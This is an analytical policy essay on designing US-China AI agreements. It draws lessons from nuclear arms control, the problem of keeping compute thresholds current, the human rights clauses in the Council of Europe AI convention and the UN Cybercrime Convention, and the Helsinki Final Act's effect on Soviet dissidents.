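New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. When Trump, Putin and Xi met in November, they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reports.

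An expiry date gives a dissatisfied party the bargaining power that the non-nuclear states had in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension. But if relations are bad when the date arrives, the limits lapse. Permanent treaties avoid this, but a government can still leave them. The ABM Treaty lasted only as long as the United States, the larger power, thought it useful.

### Keeping a compute threshold up to date

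A limit on training compute goes out of date much faster than a limit on nuclear warheads, which could be counted the same way in 2026 as in 1972. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that 10²⁶ FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Regulators intended to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only the few largest projects.

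A treaty meant to stop developers from reaching a dangerous level of ability would instead have to lower its threshold as methods improved. Two governments could therefore agree that the threshold was out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

Belfield estimates that GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 10,000 times as much. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. If spread evenly over the seven years from 2023, training compute would grow about 3.7 times a year. The table combines this rate with the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, starting from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

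| Time since the last review | FLOP needed to match a model that took 10²⁶ | Largest run, if it was 10²⁶ at the last review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²⁸ |

If review conferences took place every five years, like the NPT's, a developer could eventually match the original model with about a 240th of the permitted compute, and the treaty would not restrict it. A rule meant only for the largest projects would also come to cover runs 700 times smaller than the biggest. The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have happened between two conferences. Both rates are rough estimates, but even if efficiency only doubled each year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 32 in five years.

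The parties could put the training limit in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty itself. The treaty would contain the lasting duty, such as "No party shall permit training above the limit in Annex A". Similarly, parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty.

An easier procedure can still be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one for changing its list of chemicals, but the list did not include Novichok nerve agents until June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about twelve in that time.

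For AI, a technical committee could meet every six months and recommend a new figure. Washington and Beijing would each have a veto, so the annex would also need a rule for disagreements. Under a treaty meant to limit capability, the threshold could fall automatically by 42 per cent every six months, to match a threefold yearly gain, unless both governments agreed on another number. A government that disliked the reduction would then have to negotiate, whereas under an ordinary veto it could keep the old limit by doing nothing.

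The automatic rule could also lower the threshold too far. If efficiency only doubled each year, five years of these reductions would leave the threshold almost eight times lower than intended, and harmless projects would need permission. The governments could limit the automatic reductions to two years and then hold a full review conference. Senators might still object to a treaty whose limits changed without their vote, so the text they approved would have to state how far the threshold could change.

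## How human rights language has affected who signs

A government accepts or rejects a text as a whole, so one that stays out of an agreement that mentions human rights may object to that wording, to something else in the text, or to the states that wrote it. Its stated reason is a clue, though governments are not always candid. If the same government has accepted similar wording elsewhere, that is better evidence that it stayed out for another reason.

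The table compares ten texts on this point. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

| Text | What its rights wording asks | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Recognises a need to address human rights | No | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Calls on states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law | No | Led | Co-sponsored |
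| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Refers to human rights in general terms | No | Co-sponsored | Led |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Applies international law, including human rights law, to military AI | No | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Promises digital laws that comply with human rights law and no internet shutdowns | No | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
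| Paris statement, February 2025 | Supports AI that respects human rights | No | Refused | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Concentrates on human responsibility for weapons | No | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Concentrates on access to AI and voluntary cooperation | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Requires protective measures, reports and remedies | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Took no part |
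| UN Cybercrime Convention, 2024 | Rules out using the treaty to suppress rights; lets states refuse some requests | Yes, once in force | Not signed | Signed |

### Declarations and UN resolutions

The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to very little. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that governments needed to address the protection of human rights, among other issues such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. The United States and China both signed. Russia was absent because Britain, the host, had not invited it.

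The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote and limited to non-military uses. The American resolution, adopted in March, calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States joined more than 140 states in sponsoring a Chinese resolution, which is mainly about helping developing countries with AI skills and infrastructure.

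Co-sponsoring a resolution is better evidence of a government's consent than letting it pass without a vote. A government may let a resolution pass to avoid being seen blocking it, but it has to choose to co-sponsor. Even so, the American resolution left each government to judge its own systems. A Chinese official could support it while maintaining that China's censorship software complies with human rights law as Beijing understands it.

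In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to refrain from internet shutdowns and to make their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law. Russia proposed an amendment on domestic affairs that would have left those promises in the text, but a government could have cited it whenever anyone complained about a shutdown. The amendment was defeated, and the UN General Assembly then adopted the compact without a vote.

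Two democracies, the United States and Britain, refused to sign a statement with human rights wording at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Neither government named human rights as its objection. Britain had signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI five months earlier, so it could accept such wording. The United States had also signed the treaty, under Biden, but Trump had returned to office by the time of the summit.

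A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It relies on voluntary projects to spread access to AI, train workers and link scientific institutions. The United States may have endorsed the declaration this time because it committed signatories to less on rights, but the voluntary projects also contained little that Washington could regard as regulation.

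Support for the military declarations fell as they became more detailed. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023. The more specific Seoul blueprint of September 2024 listed human rights law among the rules that apply to military AI and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the blueprint and China did not. The Chinese Foreign Ministry gave no specific reason. China had accepted stronger human rights wording that March, but for civilian systems, so it may have objected to applying human rights law to its armed forces. The nuclear sentence seems a less likely obstacle, since Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden that November.

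In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments at a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles on matters such as clear chains of command, and the United States and China were not among them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which each government is afraid to limit itself alone. If he is right, the United States and China would probably also have declined to endorse a text that never mentioned human rights.

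The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had a human rights theme, but it provides little evidence of how rights language affects who signs, because the co-chairs issue a summary rather than a text for governments to sign. The United States sent a low-ranking delegation, but this is at least as consistent with its general opposition to UN governance of AI as with any dislike of the theme.

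### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls the Council's AI convention the first binding international treaty on the subject. Negotiators finished the convention in March 2024, and it opened for signature that September.

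The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) combines four of the five forms of commitment described earlier. Its preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". Article 21 is a savings clause. Governments must provide remedies for violations, and must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention lacks the fifth form, a specific prohibition. Each government must assess whether certain uses need a ban, but it does not have to ban any.

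Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide who receives a disability benefit. Under the convention, its government would have to do the following:

1. Assess the risks to human rights, and where appropriate require tests before the agency first uses the system.
2. Keep monitoring the system for harm, and document what it finds.
3. Make sure that a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision.
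4. Give the applicant an effective way to complain to a competent authority.
5. Set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance with the convention.

These duties are heavily qualified. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its present laws are good enough need not change them. Governments owe remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in a way that fits their domestic legal systems. Hoxtell notes that the convention creates no new rights and instead applies existing ones to AI. People whose governments have accepted few human rights treaties would therefore gain less from it.

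Negotiators worded the privacy passage to make room for states with different laws. A Council of Europe draft from December 2023 still contained several competing versions. One referred to the protection of personal data for parties to the organisation's 1981 data convention, which the United States has not joined. The final preamble mentions privacy rights "as applicable and conferred, for example" by that convention, so a government can cite another source of protection.

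#### What the convention leaves out

The convention covers little of what the United States and China are discussing. It excludes national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although it records an understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights law. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not normally govern a large training run, a cyber weapon or a system that selects military targets.

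One of the main disputes was over private companies. The convention covers a company working for a public authority in the same way as the authority itself. For other companies, each government must address the risks but may choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

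Hoxtell interviewed participants and reconstructed who wanted what.

| Issue | Who wanted narrower duties | Who wanted broader duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | United States, with Britain, Canada and Japan | European Commission and civil society groups | Governments must address the risks but choose the means |
| National security | European Commission, acting for the EU | United States and civil society groups | Exclusion, with a reminder of international law |
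| Early research | Most governments | Civil society groups | Exclusion, unless tests could affect rights |

American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on the use of AI by public bodies and companies working for them. Congress was still debating how to regulate private firms, and Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let governments exempt them. The EU was writing an AI Act that covers public and private developers, so such a rule would have required little more of European firms.

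The United States avoided a rule that would have applied every duty in the convention to its companies unless the government openly exempted them. But a government that did nothing about private risks would still break the convention, so Hoxtell slightly overstates the outcome in concluding that the American approach won and that the convention exempts most private-sector activity.

The EU and the United States reversed roles on national security. EU member states, citing the EU treaty, insisted on keeping security, intelligence and defence out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. American officials wanted it included. According to Hoxtell, one reason was that any government could join the convention, and including national security would mean China could not join without accepting limits on how its security services used AI.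 Biden's officials also saw the convention as a possible tool in their competition with China.

According to this account, which is based on interviews, the American negotiators wanted demanding human rights duties partly because they expected a rival to refuse them. China never had to accept or refuse them, because neither it nor Russia took part in the negotiations. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A state that did not help draft the convention can join only after it has entered into force and the existing parties have unanimously agreed to invite it. The absence of China and Russia therefore reflects whom the organisers included and is not evidence that either government rejected a human rights clause it was free to accept.

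#### Many signatures and one ratification

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* had 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU is the only signatory known to have ratified it, which it did in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

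The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four ratifications still missing must come from countries that are, such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. Some websites nevertheless claim the convention is in force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives a starting date of 1 November 2025 and lists Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. Britain and Norway had only signed, and France was covered only by the EU's signature.

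The EU could ratify easily because it had already passed the AI Act, and it has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through that law. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's duties directly to private companies. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" instead. The United States has not yet filed a declaration, and Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under Trump.

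Slow ratification has ordinary causes, such as parliamentary approval and legal reviews. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, also presents an argument by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". He argues that governments gain a good reputation by signing a binding treaty before its institutions start work. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out, and some governments may prefer to postpone that scrutiny. A signature still has some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

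European negotiators gave up a stronger default rule for companies to broaden participation in the convention. The concession helped to win the signatures of the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but none of the four has ratified. Without it they might not have signed, and the convention would have looked like a purely European project.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

No binding AI text has yet shown whether Russia, China and Western states can accept the same human rights safeguards. The closest comparison is the UN Cybercrime Convention, which all of them negotiated. Russia proposed it in 2017, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi*. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. The convention requires states to criminalize acts such as breaking into computer systems, and helps police in one country obtain electronic evidence from another.

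Critics feared that governments would use it to pursue dissidents abroad. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The Final Call*, a brief for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a Geneva research group, identify three main safeguards:

- Article 6 rules out any reading of the convention that permits the suppression of human rights, including free expression and peaceful assembly. The crucial paragraph grew out of a proposal that Canada made for 66 states and the EU.
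- Article 24 requires limits on police powers, such as independent review, a justification for using them and an effective remedy for abuse.
- Article 40, paragraph 22, lets a government refuse legal help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the other wants to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality or political opinions, among other grounds. New Zealand proposed it.

#### The votes to delete the safeguards

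Iran opposed explicit references to human rights provisions throughout the negotiations. In January 2024 it argued that the committee was not writing a human rights treaty and that the UN convention on corruption did not refer to such treaties. Thirteen other governments supported it, including China, Russia, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia (GI-TOC, 2024).

In the final hours of the negotiations, on 8 August 2024, Iran demanded votes on removing Article 24, the second paragraph of Article 6, the refusal clause and provisions on child sexual abuse material. It lost every vote. The proposal to remove the Article 6 paragraph failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*. Iran needed a two-thirds majority, or 84 of the 125 governments voting for or against.

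Infosecurity Magazine names Russia, India, Sudan, Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Libya among Iran's supporters in that vote. Its list is incomplete and does not include China, which may have voted with Iran, voted against it or abstained. The committee then approved the whole convention without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2024). In its closing statement, *Explanation of Position* (2024), Iran's delegation said that it attached great importance to human rights and presented its objections as technical.

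#### Who signed afterwards

Most of these governments attended the signing ceremony for the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, which suggests that they found its safeguards tolerable. In May 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 76 signatories, including China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the EU.

Nine of the 14 governments that opposed explicit human rights references in January 2024, counting Iran, had signed by then. That is 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent of all UN members (74 of 193). These governments mostly wanted the powers to collect evidence and were not attracted by the safeguards. But most of the open opponents of the human rights wording accepted it to get something they valued.

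India, Pakistan, Syria, Yemen and Eritrea had opposed the references and had not signed. India is the most important of them because it also voted to delete the Article 6 paragraph. It might have declined to sign partly because of the safeguards, but it gave no reason, and many governments that supported the safeguards had not signed either.

The United States, Canada and New Zealand, among the strongest supporters of safeguards, did not sign the convention in Hanoi, and none of them was on the list of signatories in May. Canada and New Zealand had led an unsuccessful effort to limit the convention to the crimes it lists. The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries in signing UN cybercrime* describes the American refusal. After the General Assembly adopted the convention, the State Department, then under Biden, told The Record that it shared concerns about misuse but also pointed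 to the clause against suppressing rights. The Trump administration, which decided not to sign in Hanoi, is wary of UN treaties in general, so concern about human rights can explain at most part of the American position.

None of these decisions is final, since the convention remains open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. By May 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified. Qatar refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and its social values. None of the three made a reservation against the human rights safeguards, possibly because they expected the safeguards to restrict them little.

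#### The critics' case

Critics of the convention think its safeguards are too weak for the investigative powers it contains. The digital rights group EFF points out that states must adopt most of these powers but have discretion over how to apply the safeguards. Walker and Oliveira likewise object that Article 24 relies too much on domestic law. If a country's courts do not review surveillance independently, the article gives foreigners little protection from that country's police.

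This is more serious because governments can share electronic evidence on any offence that carries a prison sentence of at least four years, even if it has nothing to do with hacking. Suppose a country imprisons people for five years for insulting its president online. Its police could ask another country for a critic's private messages. Officials there would be allowed to refuse but would not have to, and they might not recognise the political motive if the police described the case as fraud. A government can also order a company to keep a demand for data secret, so the critic might never learn about the surveillance and never seek the remedy that Article 24 provides for.

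Walker and Oliveira also criticise the lack of a mandatory review mechanism and of any guaranteed role for outside groups. Negotiators removed human rights training from the provisions on technical assistance, which mostly help police collect and trace data. In a poor country, the UN might therefore pay for equipment to gather evidence without paying to train the judges who should supervise its use.

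Walker and Oliveira still regard the safeguards as an improvement on other criminal justice treaties. A government that wants to reject an abusive request can now cite the treaty, which makes refusal less of a diplomatic insult. But the protection depends on that government wanting to refuse, and if both governments want to silence the same exile, neither has a reason to invoke the clause.

### What general wording gave up

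No government that stayed out of these ten texts is known to have named human rights wording as its reason. Britain objected in Paris to vagueness and to the treatment of national security, and the prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described better explains the result in A Coruña. Human rights wording might have mattered in two cases, China's refusal in Seoul and India's absence from the cybercrime convention, but the evidence is not strong in either.

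Some human rights clauses could still deter states from signing. Negotiators often soften a clause before any state has to refuse it, so the agreed texts mostly contain wording that states found acceptable. If the Council of Europe had insisted on full duties for private companies, the United States would probably have stayed out, and its refusal would now count as evidence that strong rights wording reduces participation.

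Much of the softening of the human rights language is in a few phrases. Article 6 of the cybercrime convention refers to "applicable" human rights law and does not mention the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Walker and Oliveira wanted it to name as a minimum. Russia and Iran have ratified the Covenant, so its guarantee of free expression applies to them. China has only signed it, so Chinese officials could argue that the guarantee does not bind them. Naming the Covenant would have given governments that disagree a firmer text to cite. China might then have refused to sign the convention, although nobody tested this.

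Negotiators also limited the treaties' scope and outside checks. The Council of Europe convention kept its provisions on reports and remedies but largely excluded security services and armies. The cybercrime convention applies directly to police, but no outside body has to review how they use their powers. In both cases, governments accepted human rights wording more readily where it did not let foreigners examine their most sensitive work.

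A negotiation between Washington and Beijing would be harder in one respect, because neither government can outvote the other. The cybercrime treaty's safeguards survived because more than 100 governments voted to keep them, and opponents then had to choose between the whole treaty and nothing. An American negotiator who wanted a rights clause would have to offer China something it valued as much as Russia and Iran valued access to electronic evidence.

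China has signed but not ratified a binding text with a savings clause and a right to refuse politically motivated requests. Signing commits it to less than ratifying would, but an American negotiator could point to the text as wording China has already accepted once. If an AI agreement required the two governments to help each other investigate misuse, a similar right to refuse would let American officials withhold the name of a Chinese dissident who had used an American chatbot. China could use it to protect someone it believed the United States was pursuing for political reasons. Such a right does not require a government to change how it treats its own citizens, which is probably why so many governments could accept it.

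## What the Helsinki Final Act shows about rights promises between rivals

On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and almost every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a single text on security, trade and human rights. The cybercrime convention suggests that authoritarian governments will sign rights safeguards when they want the rest of an agreement. It is too recent to show what they do afterwards, but there is half a century of evidence on the Final Act.

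### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954, according to American Diplomacy's *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014). Western governments rejected the proposal. A major reason was that it left out the United States and Canada, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2016).

Moscow still wanted a conference in the late 1960s because no general peace treaty had confirmed the postwar borders. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*, Brezhnev hoped to make those borders permanent, including the one dividing Germany, and to win acceptance for Soviet rule over Eastern Europe.

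The Soviet Union had asked for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), so Western European governments could set conditions for attending. They agreed to come if the agenda included human rights, culture, contacts between peoples and the flow of information, according to Badalassi and Snyder in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*. Some requests were practical, such as letting a Soviet citizen join a foreign spouse or visit a sick relative abroad. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, did not think such things belonged in international relations. Brezhnev told the French president that he favoured wider contacts, but that if their purpose was to shake the Soviet system, "our answer will be a strong 'no'".

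Negotiators sorted the subjects into "baskets". A briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists security first, then economics, science and the environment, then human contacts and information, and finally arrangements for later meetings. The nine members of the European Community led the Western side, with help from neutral states such as Austria and Switzerland. The United States did little to press the Western case, and Henry Kissinger, its Secretary of State, dismissed part of the text as "Basket III crap". The talks took hundreds of diplomats nearly three years.

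### Frontiers and rights in the same list

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) begins with ten principles for relations between states. In the third, the signatories "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers". This gave Brezhnev most of what he wanted, but the first principle allows frontiers to be changed "in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement", so Germany could still reunite. Western governments gave up little by accepting the third principle, since none of them planned to move a border by force.

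The sixth and seventh principles are in tension. The sixth commits states to refrain from "any intervention, direct or indirect" in another's domestic affairs, while the seventh commits them to respect human rights, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief". A closing passage gives all ten principles equal weight, "each of them being interpreted taking into account the others".

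Each side could read the Act differently. If an American diplomat complained about a jailed priest, a Soviet official could call the complaint intervention. The American could answer that the sixth principle's examples of intervention are armed force, coercion and help for terrorists or violent subversion, and that a complaint is none of these. The Act named no judge to settle the matter. But it included human rights in its list of rules for how states treat each other, which made it harder to argue that foreigners had no business raising them.

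Two other passages turned out to matter. In one, the signatories confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights and duties". The other required each government to publish the whole text and make it known as widely as possible.

The Act is a political commitment. Under its own terms, it is not eligible for registration under the UN Charter's article on treaties. It contains a general promise on rights and provides for loose reporting through follow-up meetings, but it has no remedy for violations.

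Brezhnev counted the Act among his main achievements. The National Security Archive (2006), which publishes declassified documents at George Washington University, concludes that he did not fully see what the humanitarian provisions might lead to. He thought he had an understanding with Washington that the Act was about frontiers and non-interference. Some of his colleagues were more worried. According to the memoirs of Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, Gromyko reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house, as it did for about ten years.

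### Monitors and arrests

Soviet newspapers printed the Act, and some readers took its promises seriously. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in the apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident. The group collected evidence of violations and sent it to the governments that had signed the Act. The KGB, the Soviet security service, declared the group illegal three days after it was founded. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania and Georgia within nine months.

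In Czechoslovakia, the playwright Václav Havel and others launched Charter 77 in January 1977. Its declaration cited both the Final Act and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Czechoslovakia had ratified and printed in its law collection in 1976. Charter 77 was therefore partly the result of a binding treaty, which China has not ratified.

The groups needed a foreign audience because courts and newspapers at home would not help them. If the authorities dismissed a teacher for going to church, for example, Orlov's group could record the case and pass it to foreign journalists and embassies. A Western delegate could then raise it at the next follow-up meeting, and foreign radio stations could broadcast it to Soviet listeners. In 1976 the US Congress set up its own monitoring commission, with twelve legislators and three officials. Bloed (2023), in *Book Review Human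 Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, recalls that the State Department and the White House disliked having legislators intrude on foreign policy.

The KGB held back at first because arrests might have damaged détente, the relaxation of tension with the West, and 1975 and 1976 were unusually quiet years. By 1977 détente was bringing Moscow fewer benefits and the monitors looked more dangerous, so the leadership decided to crush them. Arrests and sentences increased sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983. Orlov received seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. The KGB eventually arrested or exiled every founding member, and the few people still free dissolved the group in 1982. In Prague the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations.

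Many people who relied on the Act were therefore worse off for it during its first eight years. The timing also suggests that Moscow's early restraint depended on what it was getting from the wider relationship.

### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

The Act set a date for only one follow-up meeting, in Belgrade in 1977. Jimmy Carter's delegation named individual prisoners there, and Soviet delegates objected that this was interference. The short closing document did not mention human rights, but the governments agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980. Snyder's *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009) describes how bleak the Eastern monitors' prospects had become by then. Helsinki Watch, a new American organisation that later grew into Human Rights Watch, took up their cases and publicised the stories of individual prisoners.

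The Madrid meeting broke off for months after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. The meeting ended in September 1983 with a trade in which the Soviet Union got the conference on military security it wanted and Western governments got expert meetings on human rights and on contacts between families.

The Vienna meeting, which ran from 1986 to 1989, was the first that campaign groups could attend. Anatoly Marchenko, a founder of the Moscow group, died in prison in December 1986, a month after the meeting opened. That month Gorbachev let Sakharov return from internal exile, and early in 1987 his government released well over a hundred political prisoners. Soviet diplomats had meanwhile unexpectedly offered to hold a human rights conference in Moscow, and Western governments asked for better conduct before they would agree to come. *Perhaps Without You, Our Revolution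 Would Not Be* (Snyder, 2011) links this demand to some of Gorbachev's concessions, including prisoner releases and exit visas for people the authorities had refused for years. The bargaining worked much as it had in the early 1970s, since Moscow again wanted a conference that other governments could refuse to attend.

More than thirteen years after the Act, the Vienna document of January 1989 let any signatory ask another about a particular case and required the other to answer.

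### The Stockholm agreement on inspections

The Act's military provisions were also weak at first. Governments agreed to announce large exercises, but only on "a voluntary basis". The security conference they agreed to in Madrid opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and produced much stricter rules in September 1986.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
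| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the frontier | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Required at larger exercises |
| Inspections | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

Under the Stockholm rules, a government that suspected a hidden exercise could have inspectors there within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and the host could keep inspectors away from restricted sites. American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The rules were not legally binding, but under them the Soviet Union admitted foreign inspectors, whom it had long regarded as spies.

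The Helsinki Final Act's weak political commitment on military openness grew into a stronger one, but it took eleven years and a new Soviet leader. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm himself to announce that his government would accept inspections, which would have been hard to imagine a year or two earlier.

Gorbachev's change of policy probably led to both military cooperation and agreement on human rights. In the foreword to Fry's book on the Helsinki process, the American general Paul Cerjan writes that military cooperation became possible as agreement on human rights solidified. The dates fit this account poorly, because the Soviet Union accepted inspections several months before it released prisoners in large numbers and more than two years before the Vienna document.

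### How much the Act changed Soviet conduct

Daniel Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Act contributed directly to the fall of communism in Europe, but does not claim it was the only cause. Opposition groups that shared little else could unite around promises their rulers had signed. His earlier chapter, *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), adds that the Act gave Western activists and officials a reason to work with those groups. Governments that had long controlled all public life then faced new challenges.

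Snyder (2011) gives more credit to the international network of monitors, which she argues historians have underrated. She says the network worked largely through Western governments, which made compliance with the Act part of high-level diplomacy. She describes the Helsinki process as one factor in Gorbachev's thinking. Bloed, who helped found the Dutch Helsinki committee, admires her book but thinks it slightly overestimates the activists' influence. He points out that Moscow invited some of them to win Western support for its own conference, so the invitations do not prove that the activists caused the change in policy. Soviet leaders had also decided for themselves that the country could not develop without treating its citizens better.

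Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, think economic pressures influenced Soviet foreign policy much more than earlier scholars had recognised. In their account, production was becoming international, the Soviet Union was largely cut off from this change, and the cost of competing with the West kept rising. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites Wohlforth's suggestion that new ideas about policy began to reach the top leadership in 1982 and 1983. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the reformers around Gorbachev, who could have responded to decline in other ways.

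The order of events counts against the simplest version of Thomas's claim, because repression grew worse for eight years after the signing and eased only under Gorbachev. It also counts against economic decline as a full explanation, because arrests peaked in 1983, just when the leadership was starting to worry about decline. A different leader might have continued the repression and cut spending elsewhere.

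Comparing countries also gives mixed results. Romania signed the Act, and Nicolae Ceaușescu ran one of the harshest governments in the bloc until an uprising overthrew him in December 1989. Albania refused to sign, but its communists had lost power by 1992. Neighbouring communist governments had fallen first, though, so the Act may have affected Albania indirectly.

The Act seems to have helped once a Soviet leader wanted reform. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in CEPA's *Reliquary* (2025), observes that Gorbachev could present his reforms as carrying out principles the Soviet Union had already accepted. *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (Suri, 2024) also gives leaders a prominent place alongside economic and social forces. Within about two years, the Act changed what dissidents and Western diplomats did, but it had much less effect on how the Soviet government treated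 its people until that government had its own reasons to change.

### What statistical studies of rights treaties add

We can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without the Final Act, but researchers have compared many countries' rights records before and after they ratified human rights treaties. These treaties are legally binding, so the results apply only indirectly to a nonbinding text like the Act.

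In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined the records of 166 countries over about four decades in five areas of human rights, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than she would have expected given their wealth, politics and other circumstances. She suggested that ratifying a treaty brings a government praise and eases pressure on it, while weak monitoring means it faces few consequences for violating the treaty.

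Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using data on repression in 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying human rights treaties did not reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to improve. They called this the paradox of empty promises, because a government may sign a treaty insincerely and still give activists a standard to use. They later found that ratification had no effect in the most repressive countries, even after fifteen years.

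Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), was more optimistic. She thought earlier studies had not adequately accounted for governments choosing whether to ratify. If a government ratifies during a crisis, for example, the crisis may cause both the ratification and the abuses that follow. Simmons tried to separate a treaty's effect from the effects of whatever led a government to ratify it. To do this, she used factors that affect ratification but should not affect abuse directly, such as a country's ratification procedure. She found improvements mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies have less need of a treaty, while people in stable dictatorships have no courts or free associations through which to use one.

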